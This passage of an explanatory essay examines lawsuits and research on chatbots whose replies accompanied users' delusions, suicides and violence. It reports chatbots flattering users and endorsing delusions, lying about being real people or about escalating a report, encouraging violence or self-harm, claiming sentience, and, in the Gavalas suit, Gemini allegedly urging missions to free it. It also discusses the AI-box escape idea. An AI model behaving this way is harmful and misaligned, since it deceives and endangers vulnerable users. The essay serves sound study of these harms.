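He finally changed his mind after describing the discovery to another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which put the chance that it was real at close to 0%. Accounts differ on how the agencies' silence affected him. His lawyers say it made him more paranoid, while WAER (2026), a public radio station that carried an interview with him, reports that it first made him doubt the discovery. It may have had both effects at different times. He had no history of mental illness, but afterwards he had suicidal thoughts, and he is now in therapy.

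In this case too, the evidence includes more than the excerpts lawyers chose. Fortune (2025) reports that the conversation was more than a million words long. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, studied the full log and found that ChatGPT had made false statements about itself. One of them appears in the complaint. When Brooks asked ChatGPT to report what had happened, it said it would escalate the conversation within OpenAI for review, which his lawyers say was a lie.

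OpenAI withdrew its over-agreeable update at the end of April 2025, and Brooks asked about pi in May, so that update can't fully explain what happened to him, though the model that replaced it may still have agreed too easily. OpenAI called the situation "incredibly heartbreaking" in a statement quoted in Canadian Lawyer's *Ontario recruiter sues OpenAI*, and said that it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress and guide people towards real-world support.

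### Travelling to meet a character

On the evening of 25 March 2025, Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef in New Jersey, left home with a suitcase to catch a train to New York. His family learned from his phone that he was going to see "Big sis Billie", a chatbot character that Meta had created for Messenger. He had never fully recovered his mental focus after a stroke and had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood. On the way to the train, he fell near a car park, and he died three days later.

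Horwitz (2025) drew on the full transcript for the Reuters investigation *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*. Wongbandue first addressed the character as a sister and said she should visit him. The chatbot turned the talk to romance, confessed feelings "beyond just sisterly love", and offered to come to New Jersey that weekend. He put this off and suggested visiting her instead. He asked several times whether the character was real. The chatbot assured him that it was and gave him a street address and a door code.

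He was the first to mention a visit and the first to suggest that he do the travelling. The chatbot proposed a definite date, made it romantic, and told him two lies. Without them, he would have had nowhere to go. His daughter Julie thought the chatbot was giving her father what he wanted to hear, but asked why it had to lie about being real.

The whole exchange is about a thousand words long, roughly a thousandth the length of Brooks's, so a long conversation isn't always necessary, at least when the person is already confused. A label at the top of the chat identified the messages as AI-generated, but the first few replies pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" stayed beneath the character's name, next to a blue tick like the one Meta uses to mark a profile as authentic.

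Meta declined to comment on the death. Its internal standards did not prohibit its chatbots from claiming to be real people or proposing to meet. Four months after Wongbandue died, a Reuters reporter tried Billie and other Meta characters, and they often suggested meeting in person without prompting. This suggests the invitation to Wongbandue was not just a response to his garbled messages.

### Harming others

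In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology executive in Connecticut, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. He had posted hours of video of his conversations with ChatGPT in the preceding months. When he wrote that his mother and a friend of hers had tried to poison him, ChatGPT replied that it believed him. It also told him he wasn't crazy. Benesch's *AI Reporter* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, summarises a later suit alleging that GPT-4o intensified a man's delusions about brain implants and assassination plots before a murder-suicide.

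The evidence consists of chat excerpts, and Soelberg chose most of them. When the estate of his mother, Adams, sued in December 2025, the Associated Press reported that the public chats contain no conversation about Soelberg killing her or himself. The estate said OpenAI had refused to hand over the full history. We therefore can't tell whether he and ChatGPT ever discussed killing, or who raised it first if they did. The excerpts show only that ChatGPT endorsed the belief that made his mother look like an enemy. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it would review the filings.

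In another case, a chatbot's words about violence were much more explicit. Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues, who review several cases for a psychiatry podcast, quote ChatGPT encouraging a man named Taylor to "spill their blood in ways they don't know how to name". He died soon afterwards in a confrontation with police. ChatGPT begins the quoted passage by approving of something Taylor had already expressed, so he seems to have been angry before ChatGPT encouraged him.

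### Suicide

The earliest widely reported case is that of a Belgian man who died by suicide after talking to Eliza, a character on an app called Chai. The newspaper La Libre reported the case in March 2023, using conversations that his widow had provided. He was in his thirties and desperately anxious about climate change, and over six weeks Eliza became his confidante. By his widow's account, he proposed sacrificing himself if Eliza would look after the planet, and the character didn't try to dissuade him. She believed that he would still be alive without those conversations, though she could not have known this. The evidence, which consists of excerpts and family testimony, suggests that he was the one who raised the idea of suicide. Chai's makers responded by adding a message that directs users who mention suicide to help.

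Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died in February 2024 after about ten months on Character.AI, a service on which users talk to invented characters. His favourite was modelled on a queen from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, included excerpts from their chats in her lawsuit. When he wrote about killing himself, the character told him not to talk like that. In their last exchange, he said he could come home to it right away, and it urged him to. Garcia reads this as encouragement to die. It may also have been the next line of a romance in which "home" had no particular meaning, since the program had no way to detect what he was about to do. The published excerpts don't establish who first brought up suicide. Character.AI declined to discuss the suit with Reuters, but said it tells users prominently that its characters aren't real people.

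Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died on 11 April 2025. According to his parents' lawsuit, as reported by Fortune (2025), he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork, and over months and thousands of exchanges it became his "closest confidant". The Raines allege that it gave him information about suicide methods and discouraged him from letting his family see a sign of what he was planning. They also allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but never ended them.

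OpenAI responded in a November 2025 filing, described in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said that ChatGPT had directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he'd had suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it. OpenAI concluded that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT".

Both sides could be quoting accurately, since thousands of exchanges could include both a hundred referrals to a helpline and several replies that did terrible harm. Raine's history of suicidal thoughts, which OpenAI points to, is good evidence that the idea of suicide came from him. It is much weaker evidence about whether the chatbot contributed to his death, because a bad reply might push someone who already has such thoughts further. Raine died about two weeks before the April update, so it played no part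 in his death.

One of the 2026 suits is unusual in alleging that the user's troubles began with the chatbot. Mathias Habib was 15, and his family says he had no history of mental health problems. His lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) allege that over three months ChatGPT led him "unprompted" into philosophical conversations that convinced him that life was suffering and death was freedom. They add that a police investigation found no cause in his family or emotional life.

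If the full log confirms this, Habib's case would be the clearest example here of a chatbot introducing the idea rather than only strengthening it. So far the claim rests on a summary by the plaintiffs' lawyers. "Unprompted" is also ambiguous in a philosophical discussion. A boy who asks what makes a good life might get an answer about suffering, and his lawyers could fairly say that he never asked about death. A jury would want to see which questions he asked just before the subject changed.

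Most of the other allegations follow the more familiar order. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a suit by a man with bipolar disorder who survived a suicide attempt. He says that he shared his delusions with ChatGPT, and that it drove him deeper into them and encouraged him to end his life. Other suits are about what the chatbot failed to do. *Another parent has filed a wrongful death suit against OpenAI* (Washenko, 2026) reports a parent's claim that ChatGPT did not do enough to prevent a suicide, which may be a serious failure but is not persuasion.

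### Who raised the act first

The table sets out the eight main cases.

| Person | Product and duration | Best evidence | Who first raised the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgian man | Chai, six weeks | Excerpts and his widow's testimony | The user |
| Setzer | Character.AI, about ten months | Excerpts in a complaint | Unclear |
| Wongbandue | Meta's Big sis Billie, about 1,000 words | Full log, seen by reporters | The user mentioned a visit; the chatbot made it a definite invitation |
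| Raine | ChatGPT, several months | Excerpts from both sides | The user, by OpenAI's account |
| Torres | ChatGPT, about a week | Full log of that week, seen by reporters | The chatbot, after he asked how to escape |
| Brooks | ChatGPT, three weeks | Full log, studied by a researcher | The chatbot, by his account |
| Soelberg | ChatGPT, several months | Excerpts, mostly his own choice | Unknown |
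| Habib | ChatGPT, three months | His lawyers' summary | The chatbot, by his lawyers' account |

In each of the three cases with full logs, the user began with a wish or a suspicion, and the chatbot supplied something practical that the user didn't have, such as an instruction about pills, the draft of a warning or an address. The chatbots therefore did more than agree with the users. But none of the three logs shows a chatbot choosing an outcome at the start and steering a reluctant person towards it. Jonathan Gavalas's family alleges something closer to this about Google's Gemini.

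The suicide cases fit this pattern less well. In the Belgian case, and in Raine's according to OpenAI, the person brought up the idea, and the dispute is over whether the chatbot should have resisted it more firmly.

### The lawsuits in late 2026

Garcia's suit against Character.AI came closest to a ruling on principle. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of it proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which she had also sued, agreed to settle with her and several other families on undisclosed terms. The settlement ended the case before a court decided whether the chatbot had contributed to her son's death.

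Most of the suits against OpenAI are now in a single proceeding in San Francisco. Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated twelve of them, including those of Brooks, the Raines and Adams's estate, in the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February. He also paused them until a trial judge was in place. OpenAI had supported the request to coordinate the cases, while the Raines and the bank acting for Adams's estate had opposed it. The Volokh Conspiracy, a law professors' blog, published the plaintiffs' motion in *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), with a warning that the motion is naturally partisan. Five of the eight cases in the motion involve the deaths of people aged 16 to 48.

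By 1 December there were 33 coordinated suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), which covers the Habib case. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, from around the same time, describes the families as still waiting for an answer to the central question of whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

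Soelberg's estate is suing separately in federal court. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss that case or pause it while the state case over the death of his mother, Adams, went ahead. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026. He did not decide whether ChatGPT caused either death. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* quotes his reasoning that whether ChatGPT encouraged delusions in a way that caused Adams's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it did so in a way that caused her son's suicide.

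Eight state attorneys general also announced suits on 14 October, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). They filed separately but share the same lawyers, and long passages of the complaints are identical, so the suits shouldn't count as eight independent assessments of the evidence.

We might learn less about persuasion than we'd hope, even from a verdict. The Raines' *First Amended Complaint* accuses OpenAI of negligence, selling a defectively designed product and failing to warn about it. A jury could accept all of that without deciding whether ChatGPT argued with their son, agreed with him or simply kept him talking. Psychiatric Times' *The Psychiatrist's Preview of Legal Cases Against Big AI* (2026) predicts that plaintiffs will concentrate on missing warnings and on what the companies knew about the risks. The complete chat logs from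 a trial would be more useful than the verdict for comparison with the old predictions.

### What a collection of bad endings cannot show

Every case in this section became known because it ended badly. Psychiatric Times (2025), for example, found its cases by searching databases and news reports from November 2024 to July 2025 for phrases such as "chatbot adverse events" and "mental health harms from chatbots". It calls the result "necessarily anecdotal" and notes that nobody had been monitoring the harms systematically.

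The collection also has no comparison group. Suppose a chatbot had endorsed the user's false belief in 90% of the cases that ended in disaster. To interpret that figure, we would need to know how often chatbots endorsed such beliefs in similar conversations that ended harmlessly. If that rate were also 90%, endorsement wouldn't distinguish the disasters from the rest. If it were 30%, endorsement would be a strong warning sign, although people who were already more ill might also be more likely to elicit it.

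Selection probably distorts the last column of the table as well. Lawyers choosing which families to represent will prefer cases in which the chatbot seems to have started things, and editors will prefer the most startling transcripts. Three of the eight entries name the chatbot, but this doesn't mean that chatbots bring up the act in three-eighths of all crisis cases. Missing logs could distort the column in either direction, since the dead can't explain what they meant and a company with the full history may release only the parts that help its defence.

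Good outcomes rarely reach the news. In the discussion of *On ChatGPT Psychosis and LLM Sycophancy*, a post on LessWrong, one reader complained that nobody mentions a peer-reviewed study in which 3% of the chatbot users interviewed said, without being asked, that the chatbot had prevented them from attempting suicide. Another pointed out that the study collected its data in late 2021, before today's kind of chatbot existed. The study also has the same weakness as the crisis cases, because the users, like the Belgian widow, were describing what they thought would have happened without the chatbot and had no way to check.

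## Did chatbots argue people into action or agree with them?

According to most explanations, the crisis cases happened because chatbots agreed with people. If so, early predictions that AI would win people over with targeted arguments were wrong about how it would do so. There is good evidence that chatbots agreed too much, including OpenAI's own account of the update it withdrew in April 2025.

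### The April 2025 update

OpenAI began releasing the new version of GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The company had tried to make better use of users' feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and fresher data. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

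At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", which made the replies "overly supportive but disingenuous". In its longer account, OpenAI added that thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but they can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI released several changes together, so outsiders can't tell how much of the new behaviour came from the clicks.

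OpenAI's required pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered malicious use, but this update endangered ordinary users who enjoyed its replies.

Accounts differ on how clearly the staff warned the company. OpenAI says its testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. But The Decoder, summarising an investigation by The New York Times, reports that the team responsible for the model's tone found it too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. The version had reportedly won its trial because users came back more often. If so, the company was rewarding return visits as well as approval.

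*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) traces one of the first signs of trouble to March, before the update, when OpenAI's leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who were having incredible conversations with ChatGPT. The version that OpenAI restored also dated from March and, according to The Decoder, was sycophantic too. The update seems to have exaggerated a tendency the model already had.

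This is strong evidence that a company can make a chatbot more agreeable without intending to. But OpenAI's list also includes urging impulsive actions, which "agreeable" doesn't fully cover, because a chatbot can urge someone to do something they haven't proposed.

### What the chat logs contain

Studying how agreement works over months requires whole conversations. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Jared Moore, a computer scientist at Stanford, and his colleagues analysed the logs of 19 users, which contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was GPT-4o for about 81% of the messages and GPT-5 for about 12%. One user contributed 121,415 messages and another only 125, so the researchers averaged the main percentages across users to keep the heaviest user from dominating them.

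The team read samples of the logs and drew up 53 codes, or labels for kinds of behaviour, which they later cut to 28. There were too many messages to label by hand, so they had Google's Gemini 3 Flash read each one along with the three before it and score how well each code fitted, from 0 to 10. They counted a code as present in a message if it scored at least 7, or at least 9 for the codes about harm and a few others.

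To check the results, the researchers took 20 messages for each code, ten that Gemini had flagged and ten chosen at random, and had three people label each one. Gemini matched the human majority on 77.9% of these 560 messages. Its agreement with the majority was 0.57 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, while the human raters' agreement with each other was 0.61. Gemini wrongly flagged 116 messages and missed only eight, so many of the published percentages are probably too high.

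| Behaviour | Share of that party's messages | Flags that human raters confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot praises or encourages the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Chatbot ascribes grand significance to the user or the ideas | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| User endorses a delusion | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |
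| Chatbot dismisses counter-evidence | 2.7% | No flags in the sample |

The figure for grand significance, meaning claims that the user or an idea has historic, cosmic or spiritual importance, needs the most caution. If raters confirmed only 4 in 13 flags across the whole collection, the true share would be about 12%. Thirteen messages are too few for a firm correction, and the raters often disagreed about this code, but chatbots probably made such claims much less often than the published figure suggests. The figure for claims of sentience is much more reliable.

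The paper gives two figures for the share of chatbot messages that showed signs of sycophancy. Its introduction says more than 80%, while its chart caption and the authors' online summary say more than 70%. The lower figure seems to be the intended one. The paper's detailed counts can't confirm this, because they list each code separately and one message can have several. The counts do show that praise was much more common than restating the user's point, which applied to 36.3% of chatbot messages. This contradicts the paper's text, which calls restating the most common form of sycophancy.

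### Replies to suicidal and violent thoughts

Two of the researchers read every user message that Gemini had flagged as suicidal or violent. They confirmed 69 of the 81 flags for suicide or self-harm and 82 of the 133 for violence. The table gives the chance that each kind of reply appeared within the next three messages.

| Chatbot's reply | After suicidal thoughts | After violent thoughts |
|---|---|---|
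| Acknowledged the feelings | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| Discouraged harm | 56.4% | 16.7% |
| Encouraged or facilitated harm | 9.9% | 33.3% |

The paper's introduction, its chart and the online summary all give a third as the share of cases in which chatbots encouraged violence. One sentence in the paper gives 17% instead, which appears to be the figure for discouraging violence, used there by mistake.

Even the correct figure is uncertain. Only two users sent five or more violent messages, so a few conversations may account for much of it. The researchers checked the users' messages by hand but used Gemini to classify the chatbots' replies. In the validation sample, human raters confirmed only three of the ten replies that Gemini had flagged as encouraging violence.

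Some replies were nevertheless appalling. One user wanted to kill people at an AI company because he believed they had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot accepted his belief and his aim but suggested a new plan, which was to try to resurrect her first and then take revenge.

### How agreement can change a belief

Agreement can make people much surer of an idea that they hold only weakly.

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 1% chance, or odds of 1 to 99, that she has made a great discovery. She describes it to a chatbot, and the chatbot agrees that she has. She treats the reply like the opinion of a fair-minded expert, who would be twice as likely to agree if the discovery were real as if it were not. Each time the chatbot agrees, her odds double. After seven replies they are 128 to 99, or about 56%, and after 14 she is more than 99% sure.

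If the chatbot would have agreed whether or not the discovery was real, its replies were not evidence either way, and she should still put the chance that it was real at 1%. She did the arithmetic correctly but was wrong about how the chatbot produces its replies.

Now suppose she knows that the chatbot agrees automatically half the time. The rest of the time it answers like an expert who would agree with probability 2/3 if the discovery were real and 1/3 if it weren't. Each agreeing reply should then multiply her odds by (1/2 + 1/3)/(1/2 + 1/6), or 1.25. Seven such replies would raise her probability that the discovery is real only to about 5%.

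### An ideal reasoner can still spiral

In this example the chatbot always agrees and the user always raises the same idea. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated a conversation in which the user can change her mind. Each round has four steps:

1. The user gives an opinion on a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are dangerous. Someone who is 70% sure that they are will say so 70% of the time.
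2. The chatbot privately receives two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth.
3. The chatbot reports one piece. An impartial reply truthfully reports one at random. A sycophantic reply makes whichever claim best supports the opinion the user has just given, even if the claim is false.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

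The user starts out 50% sure of the false answer, and the conversation lasts 100 rounds. The researchers call it a catastrophic spiral if she becomes at least 99% sure. Each report for the false answer multiplies her odds by 60/40, or 1.5, so reaching 99% takes 12 more reports for it than against it.

Researchers simulated 10,000 conversations at each of 11 levels of chatbot sycophancy. Catastrophic spirals, in which the user becomes confident in a false answer, were very rare with an impartial chatbot. They were significantly more common when only 10% of replies were sycophantic, and occurred in half the conversations when all replies were. The simulated chatbot was not set up to promote either answer. If the user leans towards the false answer early on, the chatbot supports it, so she becomes surer and voices it more often. A comparison chatbot that made false claims at random, whatever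 the user thought, caused fewer spirals at every level.

The researchers then limited the sycophantic chatbot to true evidence, although it could still choose which piece to report. Spirals became rarer but didn't disappear, because the chatbot could still pick true facts that supported a false belief. Each of the two pieces has a 40% chance of pointing to the false answer, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.6², or 64%. When the user voices the false answer, a chatbot that is always sycophantic can therefore support it with a true fact 64% of the time, compared with 40% for an impartial chatbot. When she voices the true answer, she hears a misleading fact only if both pieces are misleading, which happens 16% of the time.

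Let *q* be her confidence in the false answer. The chance that the next report favours that answer is 0.64*q* + 0.16(1 − *q*), which exceeds one half when *q* is above about 71%. Below that point, the facts tend to move her back towards the truth, and above it, the chatbot's selection of facts tends to move her further from it. If the chatbot may also lie, the turning point is 50%, which is where she starts. Restricting it to facts gives her some protection, but three misleading reports in a row at the start would raise her confidence in the false answer to 77%, above the turning point.

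Warning the user also helped. In another version, she knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and estimated how sycophantic it was from its replies. Spirals became much rarer, but they were still more common than with an impartial chatbot when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic. Above 50% they declined, because she could easily detect that much flattery. A chatbot restricted to facts misled warned users more often than one that could lie. Chandra and colleagues suspect this is because selected facts leave fewer signs of sycophancy.

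The paper's title makes the result for warned users sound more alarming than it is. A person who reasons correctly and knows how common each kind of chatbot is will be wrong at most once in every 100 times she is 99% sure. So if she starts out 50% sure, at most about 1% of her conversations can end in a catastrophic spiral, averaged over those chatbots. The high rates are for users who mistake a sycophantic chatbot for an impartial one. Chandra and colleagues point out that even a very low rate matters when a product has a billion users.

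The simulation shows that sycophancy could be enough to cause a spiral, even if the chatbot has no plan and the user's reasoning is sound. But the sycophantic chatbot both tells the user she is right and gives her evidence, such as a news story about a bad reaction to a vaccine. This is a kind of argument, although the chatbot will argue for whichever side the user is on.

### Who influenced whom

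A chatbot could also repeat a delusion without affecting the user. Mehta, Moore and colleagues tested this possibility in *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), using nearly the same set of messages. In their statistical model, a message that endorses a delusion makes later delusional messages more likely, and this effect fades over time. They estimated its size and duration separately for each combination of user and chatbot.

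| Influence | Time for half the effect to fade | Average effect on the odds of a delusional message |
|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 0.46 turns | × 1.3 |
| Chatbot on user | 0.81 turns | × 1.5 |
| User on own later messages | 2.40 turns | × 1.5 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 2.52 turns | × 3.0 |

When the researchers removed the chatbot's influence on the user, their statistical model fitted the logs much worse, which is evidence that chatbots did more than echo their users. A user's delusional message had by far the strongest immediate effect, but it faded quickly. Over a whole conversation, the chatbot's own earlier messages had the largest effect. Once a chatbot had endorsed a delusion, it tended to keep endorsing it, which is different from agreeing with each new thing the user says.

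The user may still be responsible for some of this consistency. One person in the collection had the chatbot write a ritual message to preserve its personality and pasted it into many conversations. An instruction like that could keep a chatbot on the same theme for a long time, and the model might then overestimate the influence of the chatbot's earlier replies. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that hidden causes could distort their results. They also measured what people wrote, which may not reflect how firmly those people believed it.

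*DelusionEval* experimentally varied how much of the old conversation a newer model saw before it replied. An extra 100 messages raised the rate of delusional replies by about four percentage points but had no clear effect on sycophancy, which suggests that a long history can lead a chatbot to adopt the user's story without making it more flattering. With an extra 350 messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm when a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

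Newer models can be much better at resisting delusional conversations. Given the same conversation histories of up to 20 messages, GPT-4o produced delusional content in 50.3% of its replies and the later GPT-5.4 in 15.6%. The test doesn't show whether either model would have started such a conversation, because the histories came from delusional spirals already under way.

### Agreement, escalation and argument

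The logs strongly support the claim that chatbots agreed with these users. The chatbots praised them very often, and human raters confirmed most of the praise that Gemini flagged. As with the crisis cases, there is no comparison group, so the logs can't show that agreement set these users apart.

There is also good evidence that chatbots went further than users did. The share of messages endorsing delusions was nearly twice as high for chatbots as for users. Part of this gap may exist because chatbots tend to write longer messages, which have more room for a delusional claim. But some replies clearly added new material. One user asked for mind-blowing insights about philosophy and reality, and the chatbot invented a physics framework called "Stillness Wave Theory", which the two then developed together. Another user came to believe there was a way to see into the future after the chatbot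 explained some physics wrongly. Dupré, in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, describes a man who told Meta's chatbot to "turn up the manifestations". It replied that the world was transforming before his eyes.

Chatbots sometimes argued too. One user discussing AI sentience cited articles and accounts from people they knew as evidence against the chatbot's claims. The chatbot dismissed it and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something that others wanted to suppress. In another log, a test of the user's idea failed, and the chatbot said the project was still in its first phase. Gemini flagged at least five dismissals of counter-evidence in 16 of the 19 logs. Their actual frequency is uncertain because the validation sample contained no flagged examples for the human raters to check.

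Even if such replies are rare, they may matter a lot. Suppose the woman with the supposed discovery is 56% confident in it when a friend raises an objection that should cut her odds tenfold. Her confidence would fall to about 11% if she accepted the objection, but it stays at 56% if the chatbot talks her out of it. That one reply has as much effect on her belief as three or four agreeing ones, and she may also learn from it to ignore the next objection.

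Chatbots did argue with people, but mostly to defend ideas that the users already held or had developed with them. The beliefs in the logs also ranged from faster-than-light travel to supernatural powers, which suggests that the chatbots were not arguing for an outcome set in advance.

If the chatbots steered users toward one set outcome, it was most likely the belief that the chatbot is conscious. All 19 users wrote as if it were, and in 18 of the logs the chatbot claimed to be conscious at least five times. Moore told The Logic that conversations go on much longer after a chatbot claims to have feelings, and that one begins to think chatbots have "sort of discovered the strategy". Training that rewards long conversations or return visits could lead a chatbot to make these claims even if it had no goal of its own.

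But the evidence for this is weak. A message in a long conversation usually has more messages after it than one in a short conversation, so the study would have found the same pattern if people who were going to talk for hours anyway were also more likely to get the chatbot to claim feelings. Most of the messages whose model is known also involved GPT-4o, so we would expect the logs to be somewhat similar. In Stanford HAI's *AI’s ‘Delusional Spirals’ (and What to Do About Them)* (2026), Moore attributes the spirals less to "the evil AI" than to systems trained in ways that poorly suit how people use them.

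Mehta and colleagues point out that provoking delusions to settle the question would be unethical. But a company could choose half its users at random, stop its chatbot from telling them it has feelings, and see whether their conversations became shorter.

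## Did chatbots get people to act on the machine's behalf?

A chatbot that claims to have feelings can also ask its user for help. In Yudkowsky's AI-box scenario, an AI that aims to escape talks a person into releasing it. Since 2022, several people have done things they believed would free, protect or preserve a chatbot. To judge whether the chatbot had an aim of its own, we can ask whether the act would really have benefited it, whether it asked other users for the same thing, and whether it tried another approach when one failed.

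### Jonathan Gavalas and Gemini

Jonathan Gavalas of Jupiter, Florida, died by suicide on 2 October 2025, aged 36. His father Joel, who worked with him in the family's debt-relief business, sued Google in March 2026. O'Brien (2026), in *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old*, calls the suit the first of its kind over Google's chatbot Gemini. The complaint quotes many of Gemini's messages, but according to the Miami Herald's *Lawsuit*, it doesn't include full transcripts. No court has tested the family's allegations about the conversations and what they led Gavalas to do.

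In that account, he began using Gemini in August 2025 for video games, shopping and travel. On 12 August he tried the voice version, which responds to emotion in the user's voice, and told it it was "way too real". The next day, Google gave Gemini a memory of past conversations, and soon afterwards he began paying $250 a month for a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The chatbot then allegedly adopted a romantic persona that he hadn't asked for. ABA Journal's *Google's AI platform incited man’s death by suicide and ‘mass casualty' attempt* quotes the family's claim that Gemini convinced him it was a "fully-sentient" artificial superintelligence and that he had to lead a war to free it from "digital captivity".

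Gemini also allegedly turned him against other people. It told him that federal agents were watching him and that his father worked for a foreign intelligence service. When he asked whether this was a role-playing experience, it said no.

In late September, the family says, Gemini sent him on a 90-minute drive to a storage centre in Doral, near Miami airport. He was to intercept a truck carrying a humanoid robot that would serve as Gemini's body, and then stage a "catastrophic accident" that left no evidence or witnesses. He went with knives and tactical gear. The companies and addresses Gemini gave him were real, but no truck came. Beck reports in *When A.I. Helps Kill* that Gemini blamed government surveillance and called off the mission. On 1 October it allegedly sent him back to the storage centre to get a medical mannequin from a particular room, but he failed.

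According to the complaint, Gemini then told him that he could join it by leaving his body. He wrote that he was terrified of dying. The family alleges that Gemini encouraged him to go ahead and helped him write a farewell note to his parents.

Google describes the same conversations very differently. In *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit*, the company writes that Gemini made clear it was an AI and referred him to a crisis hotline many times, though it concedes that its models "are not perfect". A spokesperson told the Miami Herald that the conversation was fantasy role-play. According to Beck, Google adds in its motion to dismiss the suit that one of the referrals came in one of the last exchanges. Google also says in the motion that Gemini once tried to end the conversation out of concern for his safety, and that he replied that it had misinterpreted him.

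Public records show that Gavalas faced a domestic violence charge after an altercation that allegedly took place on the night his wife announced their divorce, and that the couple had stopped paying their mortgage. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, says Gavalas had no history of mental illness. The suit alleges that Google's systems flagged his account for sensitive content 38 times in five weeks without restricting it. Edelson told O'Brien that he doesn't know whether any human reviewer saw the worst conversations.

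The legal argument so far is about speech. MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026) reports that Google argued in May that the family's complaints about Gemini's design are really about what it wrote, and so raise free-speech questions. MLex reports that the family answered in June that a chatbot's output is not speech, and that Google filed its reply in July. The judge had not ruled on the motion when Beck wrote, and a ruling at this stage wouldn't establish what happened.

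### Would the missions have freed anything?

Even if every quoted message is genuine, the missions wouldn't have benefited Gemini. The model is a very large set of numbers on Google's computers, and freeing it would require someone to copy those numbers to another powerful computer. Gavalas had no access to them, and Gemini apparently never asked him to find someone who did. The plan also contradicted itself, since according to *A new lawsuit claims Gemini assisted in suicide* (Jones, 2026), he was to "ensure the complete destruction" of the truck bringing the robot. His death then removed the only person who was trying to help Gemini.

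Nobody else has reported being told by a chatbot to collect a robot in Doral. Stories about a conscious AI in captivity are much more common. Nearly all of the 19 users whose logs Moore's team studied had a chatbot that claimed to be conscious. A shared theme is weaker evidence of an aim than a shared request, because the same character could appear in many users' stories without having any aim involving them.

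The alleged messages look most like the pursuit of a goal when they change after each failure. When the truck didn't come, Gemini gave an explanation and a second target, and when that failed too, it suggested a different way for the two to be together. A machine with a stable goal would behave like this, but so would an improvising storyteller, who has to explain why the truck never came and then needs another episode. Both would keep the goal of being together and change the method, so we can't tell from the sequence alone which it was.

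The hotline referrals are evidence that the chatbot was not consistently trying to use Gavalas, since a chatbot with that aim would have had no reason to send him to people who might stop him. They don't rule out such an aim, because developers train chatbots to respond in set ways to signs of distress, and those responses could interrupt almost any other behaviour.

It also matters whether Gavalas or the chatbot began the story. According to the complaint, Gavalas never asked for the persona, but Edelson told the Miami Herald that his client's son "was asking the chatbot if it was sentient" and became convinced that it was. Both statements could be true, and only the full log would show whether the persona or the questions came first.

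Jones reports that the family accuses Google of designing Gemini to "maximize engagement through emotional dependency". On their theory, Google was trying to keep customers talking. They don't claim that Gemini wanted to be free.

### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who decided in 2022 that the language model LaMDA was sentient, resembles a gatekeeper more closely than Gavalas does. He had privileged access to the system, and Google dismissed him that July after he acted on LaMDA's behalf. He told Steven Levy of Wired that LaMDA had asked him to find it a lawyer, and that he had invited one to his house to talk to it. He couldn't have released LaMDA, but he tried to win it legal protection and public recognition, which would have benefited it if it had interests.

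In the interview that Lemoine published, much of the wish LaMDA expressed came from him. Near the beginning, he tells LaMDA he assumes it would like more people at Google to know that it is sentient, and asks if that is true. LaMDA agrees enthusiastically. A model that produces plausible replies would probably agree whether or not it wanted anything.

Nitasha Tiku, who broke the story in The Washington Post, got a different answer. When she asked LaMDA whether it ever thought of itself as a person, the answer was no. Lemoine said this was because she had never treated it like a person, so it thought she wanted a robot. If he was right, LaMDA gave Tiku the answer it took her to expect and so missed a chance to promote its supposed cause in a national newspaper.

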